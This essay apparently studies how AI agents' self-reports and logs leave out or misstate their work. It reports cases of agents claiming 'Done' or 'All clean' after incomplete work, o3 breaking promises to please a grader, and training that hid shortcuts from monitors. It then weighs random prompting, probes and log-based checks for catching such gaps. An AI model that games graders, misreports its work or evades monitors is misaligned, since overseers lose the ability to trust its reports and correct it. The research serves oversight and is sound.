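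Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the changes to the wrong place, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. An overseer who checked the log for the test results would have seen that the tests passed. To catch the error, the overseer would have had to compare the destination in the log with the one in the request.

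Information can also be lost before the agent starts writing. One agent filtered a code checker's output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". It saw that the program had checked 236 files, and it reported "All clean". That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error. The filter could have hidden warnings from the agent as well as from the user.

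Notes about an agent's progress could go wrong in the same way. After a night of failures, an agent might see one test pass and write that it is back on track. The entry would be based on a real event, but the overseer would learn more if the agent named the test and reported that the rest of the program was still failing.

### Whether training is the cause

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often an automated process, scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A grader that can't verify whether the work was done may score a persuasive but false claim of completion higher than an honest report that some of it wasn't. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about the model's own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

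They also offer a less sinister explanation. If the training tasks were easy enough that a model always did the work it reported, training would never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The model would start to mislead people only when given a task tedious enough to skip. OverclaimBench can't distinguish between these explanations because it tests models after training.

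Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, compared versions of o3 from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

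| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

*How often the model broke its promise, from Højmark and colleagues.*

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points early in training to 78 points late in training. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports showed the same pattern. In one published example, the late version broke its promise and did not tell the user.

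The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Telling it that the grader wanted completion therefore had little effect, but telling it that the grader wanted honesty had a large one. This is consistent with the model having learned during training to expect graders to reward finished tasks.

Models trained to cheat give more direct evidence that the type of training matters. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained two open models on coding tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues tested the original and cheating versions of each model under opposite beliefs about which style of code the grader preferred. Changing the belief shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choice of style by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For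 Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version.

This evidence bears only indirectly on agents' logs of their own states. The increase over time comes from a single training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Breaking a promise is also more deliberate than leaving something out of a note. But if a model's honesty depends this much on what it thinks a grader wants, what it writes about its own state may depend on who it thinks will read the log and what they hope to find. An agent might play down strain for a reader who seems to want steady progress, or exaggerate it for one who seems to be looking for problems.

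Researchers could test which training pressures make agents more or less likely to leave unfinished work out of their reports. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure how such pressures affect a model's traits.

### Training that reduced disclosure

A model may also disclose less if training acts directly on what it writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that acted directly on a model's reasoning in this way. A shortcut here is a solution that scores well without doing the task as intended.

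Over the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have thought the model was taking slightly fewer shortcuts, because the fall in the share it mentioned hid the increase.

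Google also looked at a comparable run in which the model's reasoning was no longer visible during training. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the fall. But the evidence comes from one small run. It also concerns reasoning, which the model writes as part of its work, so an agent's notes could respond differently.

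A model's reasoning can become misleading even when its training doesn't target what it discloses. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before the training. In these runs, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One plausible cause is that the reward changed what the models did while the penalty preserved how they described such tasks.

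These results are a warning to anyone who wants to use a self-log for monitoring. If a developer treated entries about strain as a fault and trained the agent to produce fewer, the entries would probably become rarer, but the log would not show whether the agent was strained less often or had only stopped writing about it.

### Rewarding honest reports

If training can teach a model to hide a gap, perhaps it can also teach the model to disclose one. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure.

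On OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after that change, gave misleading reports of incomplete reviews 93.6 per cent of the time, and 48.4 per cent of the reports contained a false claim of a full review. The models might have done even worse without the training, and OpenAI trained for a different situation, so these results do not show that the training failed. Learning to admit that a task is impossible does not necessarily teach a model to admit that it skipped part of a task it could have finished. Honesty about one kind of failure seems to be a poor predictor of honesty about another, so an agent that reports a broken tool may still not mention that it is repeating the same steps without making progress.

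Højmark and colleagues found that the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, less often than the early version did. Rewarding honest reports could therefore work very well on a model that tries to satisfy its grader. But such a model may be honest only when it expects someone to check, so a developer could not assume from its good behaviour in tests that it would keep an honest log when nobody was watching.

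A developer who rewards honest reports also needs a reliable way to recognise them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the records of the work. It caught 87.0 per cent of the unfaithful claims in their sample and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the faithful ones. Because unfaithful claims were much less common, about one in eleven of the flagged claims was in fact faithful. The same underlying model caught only 59.7 per cent when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, so much of the benefit may come from telling the model what to look for. Yang and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it.

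A detector of this kind also checks only what a report contains, so an agent could avoid being flagged by making fewer claims. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents for not making false claims favours omission. That reward would push the other models in the table of incomplete reviews towards Grok-4.6's pattern of few false claims and frequent omissions. To discourage omissions, a grader has to know what the report should have mentioned. Smyth and colleagues knew this because they had a list of the files.

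Too much disclosure can also be a problem. If every agent in OverclaimBench had ended its report by saying that it had skipped some files, the agents would have disclosed the gap in all 774 incomplete reviews. But the statement would have been false in the other 366 runs, almost a third of the total, and readers could not have used it to tell which reviews to repeat.

Yang and colleagues propose a test that would penalise both faults. An evaluator would compare three reports on the same record of work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should receive the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should score well for reporting. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested whether training on these scores would make agents' reports more faithful without making the agents less productive.

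## Sampling an agent's states without relying on its choice

An agent trained to report honestly still decides which moments to report. An overseer can instead choose when to ask, or can check the agent's entries against signals the agent does not write.

### Prompts at random moments

Take again the agent that was strained at 100 of its 1,000 steps and wrote about strain at 30 of them. Suppose software picks 100 steps at random and asks for a report at each. If the agent answers accurately, about ten answers will report strain. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between such an estimate and the truth, is

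√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, whereas the log alone was wrong by 52.5. Halving the error would take four times as many prompts.

Random draws can leave long gaps, so researchers often divide the day into blocks and draw one moment from each. In *Tracking daily fatigue fluctuations in multiple sclerosis*, a device sounded an alarm at a random time in each of six 100-minute blocks, with at least 30 minutes between alarms. Software could likewise prompt an agent at one random step in every block of ten. This makes short episodes harder to miss. If every step has an independent one-in-ten chance of a prompt, the prompts will miss a ten-step stretch of strain 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10). With one prompt per block, they will miss it about one time in six on average.

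Blocks are more predictable, however. An agent that has had no prompt in the first nine steps of a block could work out that one is due on the tenth, and might tidy up its work or its notes first. *A qualitative approach to guide choices for designing a diary study* found that the most common reason researchers gave for using random or semi-random times was to keep participants from anticipating the questions or changing their behaviour because of them. The patients in the fatigue study could also postpone an answer by up to 15 minutes, so they had some choice over the moment they described. With an agent, software can hold the next step until the answer arrives.

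Spreading prompts evenly is inefficient when trouble is rare. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of the turns in conversations and agent runs were highly relevant to an eventual failure, and that these tended to come late. The overseer can use the execution log to decide which steps to sample more heavily. Suppose 80 of the 100 strained steps are among the 150 steps that follow a failed command. With 40 prompts in that group and 60 among the other 850 steps, the overseer would find about 23 strained moments instead of ten. The overseer must then weight each answer by the number of steps it represents, which is 3.75 after a failed command and about 14 elsewhere. The standard error of the estimated share of strained steps falls from about 3 percentage points to about 2.

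Each prompt should ask the agent about its current step. *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* (Leertouwer, Cramer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prompts about the present moment from prompts that ask people to look back over a short period. Asking an agent how it has been since the last prompt would make every answer a retrospective summary.

Prompting the agent at random times removes only the bias that comes from letting it choose when to report. The agent can still misjudge its state or slant its answer to suit the reader. Prompts also take time. In *The cognitive companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) had a language model assess an agent's latest steps after every second step, which took about 11 per cent of the running time. If each question took as long as one of those assessments, asking one every ten steps would take roughly 2 per cent.

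### Asking in a copy

Repeated questions can change what they are meant to measure. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment* explains that people who know which questions are coming may monitor themselves more closely and behave differently between prompts. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, people's reports of their physical activity drifted relative to a motion sensor's readings under one prompting design, but not detectably under another. An agent would have every earlier question and answer in its context, and these could influence its work and its next answer.

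The overseer can prevent this by asking the question in a copy of the agent's context and then discarding the copy, as Martorell and Bianchi did to collect their ratings. At the same point, they also asked the model several other questions, such as how it had felt while writing its last response and how the user seemed, each in its own copy. This would be impossible with a person, whose answer to one question might affect the next. Because the agent never sees the earlier prompts, it can't learn their schedule, so the overseer can safely use blocks.

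Putting a question to a copy of the agent keeps the question from affecting the agent's later work, but it can still change the state in which the copy answers. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, the probe reading at the start of one response had a median correlation of 0.50 with the reading at the start of the next. The reading taken after a rating question had a correlation of only 0.12 with the reading at the start of the next response. Most of what carried over between responses was missing from the state in which the model gave its rating.

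The overseer needs control of the harness to copy the agent, and must stop the copy from using tools. Otherwise the copy could take a real action in response to a question, such as emailing a customer, when the question was supposed to leave no trace.

### Comparing prompted and volunteered entries

Prompts give an estimate of how often an agent is strained, and comparing its answers with its log also shows how much the agent leaves out. Suppose an agent reports strain at ten of the 100 prompts, and had volunteered a strain entry at three of those ten steps. It then records about 30 per cent of its strained steps. If it volunteered 30 strain entries in all, the estimated number of strained steps is 30 / 0.3 = 100.

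Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They tag some fish, release them, and check what share of a later catch is tagged. Here, the entries the agent volunteers correspond to the tagged fish, and the entries it makes when prompted correspond to the later catch.

Three out of ten is very little data, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the recording rate is wide, from about 7 to 65 per cent. This gives an interval of about 46 to 450 for the number of strained steps. The prompts alone give a narrower interval. A better way to combine the records is to accept the 30 logged strained steps as known and use the prompts to estimate how many of the 952 steps without an entry were strained. If 95 prompts fall on those steps and seven show strain, the estimated total is 30 + 952 × 7/95 ≈ 100.

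| Method | Estimated strained steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered entries divided by recording rate | 100 | 46 to 450 |
| Prompts alone | 100 | 49 to 176 |
| Logged steps plus prompts at unlogged steps | 100 | 59 to 169 |

The recording rate is still worth having, because it tells the overseer whether the log overstates or understates strain and whether this is changing.

These methods assume independence and accurate reports. Independence means that a prompt is as likely to fall on a strained moment the agent logged as on one it didn't. Random timing mostly ensures this, but an agent that sees the prompt may be reminded to write an entry, or may decide that its answer has made one unnecessary. Prompting copies that are then discarded prevents both problems, but it doesn't correct for strain that the agent neither logs nor reports when asked. If the agent were strained at 200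 steps, and half of that strain were of this kind, the estimate would be 100.

False reports bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If the agent wrongly reported strain at 5 per cent of its ordinary moments, the prompts would produce 4.5 extra strained moments on average, with no matching volunteered entries. The recording rate would appear to be 3/14.5, or 21 per cent, and the first method's estimate would rise from 100 to about 145. The overseer also has to decide which entries match which prompts. If the agent writes at step 412 that it has been stuck for a while, the entry could match a prompt at step 405 or one at step 380. A looser matching rule yields a higher recording rate.

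Psychologists have compared the reports of wandering attention that people volunteer with those they give when prompted. *Mind-blanking* found that people volunteered an average of 5.01 reports of their mind going blank and gave 1.23 when prompted, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Earlier studies of mind-wandering had found ratios between 1.5 to 1 and 2 to 1. The paper suggests that people notice a blank mind more readily than a wandering one. But a state that comes in many brief episodes would also have a high ratio, because volunteered reports count episodes, while random prompts catch a state in proportion to the time it occupies.

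*Detecting Mind Wandering* used a task involving breathing and finger pressure to detect lapses of attention without asking participants about them. In a small sample, the lapses that people failed to report averaged 30.6 seconds, compared with 18.1 seconds for those they reported. If agents' unlogged periods of strain are also longer on average than their logged ones, the share of strained periods that receive an entry will be higher than the share of strained time that those periods cover.

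Prompts can also help to distinguish states an agent doesn't notice from states it notices but doesn't log. In *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives*, people said in about 60 per cent of mind-wandering samples that they had already noticed their minds wandering when the prompt came. In the other samples, they could hardly have reported it then without being asked. An overseer could also ask an agent whether it had noticed a state before the prompt, though the answer would be another self-report.

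*Ordered Network Analysis of Epistemic Emotions during Collaborative Problem Solving* (2026) found that curiosity, optimism and confusion were the most common of seven states under both methods, but volunteered reports were spread more evenly across the seven. A log might therefore overrepresent the rarer states, even when it ranks the common ones correctly.

### Weights and worst cases

An overseer who knows the recording rates can correct the log by weighting each entry by the inverse of its recording rate. If the agent records 30 per cent of steps with strain and 2 per cent of ordinary steps, each strain entry represents about 3.3 steps (1/0.3) and each other entry represents 50 (1/0.02). The agent's 30 strain entries then represent 100 steps and its 18 other entries represent 900, which restores the true strain share of 10 per cent.

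The weights have to be up to date. When strain doubled to 200 steps in the earlier example and the recording rate fell to 10 per cent, the log held 20 strain entries. An overseer still using 30 per cent would estimate 67 strained steps. Continued prompting can reveal such a fall, but estimating a recording rate of 30 per cent with a standard error of 5 points takes about 84 strained moments, or some 840 random prompts if a tenth of steps are strained. An overseer would probably have to pool many runs and hope that the rate was similar in all of them. Weighting also fails for a state that the agent never records, because there are no entries to weight.

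An overseer who doesn't know the recording rate can still work out which totals are possible. With no assumptions, the log's 48 entries are consistent with anything from 30 to 982 strained steps. If the agent is at least as likely to record a strained step as an ordinary one, strain can't be more common among the unlogged steps than among the logged ones, so the maximum falls to 625. An overseer who is confident that the recording rate for strain is between 10 and 60 per cent can narrow the range to between 50 and 300. That range is still wide, but comparing it with the others shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

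The same reasoning applies to unanswered prompts. If the agent answers 80 of 100 prompts and reports strain in 8 of them, the true share of prompted moments with strain is between 8 and 28 per cent, depending on what the 20 missing answers would have been.

### Probes read at every step

An overseer with access to the model's activations can read a probe at every step without asking the agent anything. This takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Reading every step removes both the agent's choice and the sampling error, but the overseer then depends on the probe, and an emotion probe may follow the text more than the agent's state. Khan and Khan did not measure activations.

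Researchers have mostly tested probes on failure and error, which they can verify. They usually report the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent would eventually fail its task, so that software could stop runs that were likely to fail. In a crafting game, the AUC was 0.86 for one model and 0.81 for another after the first round. In a shopping task, one model's AUC rose from 0.59 in the first round to 0.90 by the third, while another's was close to chance early on.

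A probe could predict failure well by recognising hard tasks, without detecting anything about how the run was going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a check for this. It puts all attempts at a task in either the training data or the test data, and measures whether the probe can tell failed from successful attempts at the same task. It also compares the probe with a simple predictor that uses only how long the run has lasted. A strain probe should get the same check, because a reading that is high throughout every difficult task gives an overseer little information about when the agent got into trouble.

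Some information about failure seems to be present in a model's activations without reaching its output. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether models could detect that their last step had not taken effect, even when a record said it had. In a shopping environment, the models' output scores achieved an AUC of 0.53 to 0.65, while probes of their activations achieved 1.00. Across all environments, the probes ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. An agent might therefore log a failed step as done even though a probe could have flagged it. The result doesn't show whether the models used this information.

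Other probes have done worse than much simpler measures. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs of three models to detect incorrect tool calls. In ordinary use, the probes had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.70, while token entropy, a measure of how undecided the model was between possible next tokens while writing the call, reached 0.72 to 0.80. Most of these differences could have been due to chance. But under an attack that tried to override the system's instructions, one model's probe fell to 0.43, so it tended to rate correct calls as more suspicious than incorrect ones, while entropy stayed at 0.76. This suggests that a probe that works in testing can fail when conditions change, and an overseer may need it most in those conditions.

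Khan and Khan came closer to probing for something like strain. They trained a probe to detect when agents were looping, drifting or stuck, and it reached an AUC of 0.84. That figure comes from only 35 examples and is the best result from the four layers they tried. The labels are a bigger problem for checking self-logs, because they came from status assessments by the same model that ran the agent. A probe trained on a model's own judgements will tend to reproduce their mistakes, so its agreement with the model's logs would be little evidence that the logs are accurate.

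Emotion probes may be useful to an overseer even if they don't detect emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) discusses a "desperation" signal in Claude Mythos Preview that stayed high until the model found a way forward, even by cheating, much as it had in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that the signal falls because the situation has changed, not because an emotion has passed. Under either explanation, the overseer could use a high reading to detect that the agent was stuck, though a low reading could mean that it had cheated.

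### Measures from the execution log

Many overseers can't access an agent's activations, but almost all can get its execution log. Repetition is the easiest sign of trouble to compute from the log. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same inputs and gets the same result. OpenHands, a program for running coding agents, uses a stricter rule and flags an agent as stuck after the same action returns the same result four times in a row.

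Across six models, an average of 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. But a single loop would be a crude warning of failure. When software kept shortening its history, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3 per cent of runs. It failed 85 per cent of the runs with a loop and 68 per cent of the rest. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that an alarm triggered by any loop would have flagged about two thirds of its failures and more than a third of its successes.

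The execution log can reveal loops that the agent cannot notice, because the log keeps calls that have dropped out of the agent's context. When Chen and colleagues deleted the record of the latest completed call from Qwen3-8B's context, the model repeated that call 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent when the record was kept.

Training can make log-based measures unreliable, just as it can written disclosure. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had eventually got it out of each loop. The share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 per cent, and the model used about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. An overseer who treated loops as the sign of a struggling agent would have seen that sign almost disappear, even though about three quarters of the tasks still failed.

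Broader monitors combine several signals. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built one that learns the normal pattern of an agent's outputs, tool calls and uncertainty in healthy runs, and raises an alarm when a run departs from it. On one set of runs, it caught 54 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 healthy runs (17 per cent). At these rates, if one run in ten failed, about a quarter of alarms would be real. The monitor also needed recalibration for each deployment. When Dubey moved it from a Qwen model to a Llama model without recalibrating it, it raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs.

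Simple checks did better on the same runs. One recomputed the agent's reported total from its tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96 per cent of failures with no false alarms in the 63 healthy runs. On 120 new runs they caught 93 per cent, again with no false alarms. They work because software can compute the task's right answer from the log. There is no such answer for strain, so an overseer interested in strain has to rely on something closer to the 54 per cent monitor.

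A measure can also seem independent of the agent's account but still rely on it. *Springdrift* places a summary of the agent's condition in its context at every cycle, including its recent success rate and failures, without asking the agent anything. But the software computes these figures from a narrative log that a language model writes after reflecting on what worked and what failed. If the model leaves out a failure, the success rate may omit it too. An overseer should trace each number back to its source.

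Better monitoring helps only if someone or something acts on the problems it reveals. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with AI tools doing part of the annotation. In most of them, the record already contained evidence that could have been used to stop the failure. The system detected the problem in a third of the runs, but its response never removed the error.

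### Testing the bias directly

The most direct way to measure bias in an agent's self-log would be to read probes at every step of long tasks while the agent chooses what to log, then compare the probe readings with the log. No published study appears to have done this.

Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, come closest. They put GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 through 120 simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering emergency patients, in which the problems grew from light to heavy over three stages. At each stage the model wrote an action plan and an assessment of the situation, and completed a standard workload questionnaire. The average workload score rose from 29.4 to 51.2 and then 65.9 out of 100. Yet only seven of the 720 plans and assessments mentioned strain on the agent itself. All seven were assessments from the middle stage, so none of the 240 texts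 from the heaviest stage mentioned it.

This pattern may mean that the agents left out their worst moments, but there are other explanations. An action plan for a busy emergency department is an odd place to mention one's own strain, and the models were not keeping a log. The script made each stage harder, so a model could have raised its workload score based on the script alone. Without probes, nobody can tell whether any internal state changed. The agents also became more open about their limits, stating them in eight action plans at the light stage and 34 at the heavy one. An overseer who searched agents' notes only for words like "frustrated" might miss trouble that the agents describe as a limit on what they can do.

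*A Novel Combination of Accelerometry and Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes a simpler design, in which stroke patients wore motion sensors, answered scheduled prompts and could also start a report themselves. The researchers planned to compare arm movement in the ten minutes before self-started reports with movement in the ten minutes before scheduled ones. For an agent, researchers could compare average probe readings in the steps before log entries it chose to write with average readings before randomly chosen steps. If the agent's choice of moment had nothing to do with its state, the averages should be about the same.

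With a reading at every step, researchers could calculate Meng's correlation between recording and state, which can't be calculated from the log alone. They could also compare recording rates between states, such as strain and satisfaction, and between stages, such as the middle of a crisis and the hour after its resolution. To study the effect of the audience, they could randomly assign agents to be told that the notes are for their own use, that an engineer will read them to fix problems, or that a manager will use them to judge the agent. They would have to check that the probe readings were similar in all the groups, because the instruction might change the agent's state as well as its willingness to write about it. They should take each reading before the agent writes the entry, so that the entry's wording can't affect the reading.

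Probe errors would usually make the log look less selective than it is. Suppose the probe flags 80 per cent of the 100 strained steps and 5 per cent of the 900 others, and its errors are unrelated to what the agent logs. It would flag 125 steps, about 25 of which would have an entry. The recording rate would then appear to be 20 per cent for strained steps instead of 30, and 2.6 per cent for ordinary steps instead of 2. The agent would seem about 7.5 times as likely to log a strained step as an ordinary one, instead of 15 times. Comparisons between audiences would be less distorted, provided the probe makes the same errors in each group.

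The experiment would need about 290 strained moments in each group to tell a recording rate of 30 per cent from one of 20 per cent with reasonable confidence. Each moment should come from a separate stretch of strain, because neighbouring steps tend to share the same state and the same decision about whether to write. Collecting that many would probably take hundreds of long runs. Researchers could also copy the agent at a random selection of the same steps, ask each copy about strain, and then discard it. If the copies readily reported strain that the agent left out of its notes, the omission would come from the agent's choice of what to record rather than an inability to report the state.
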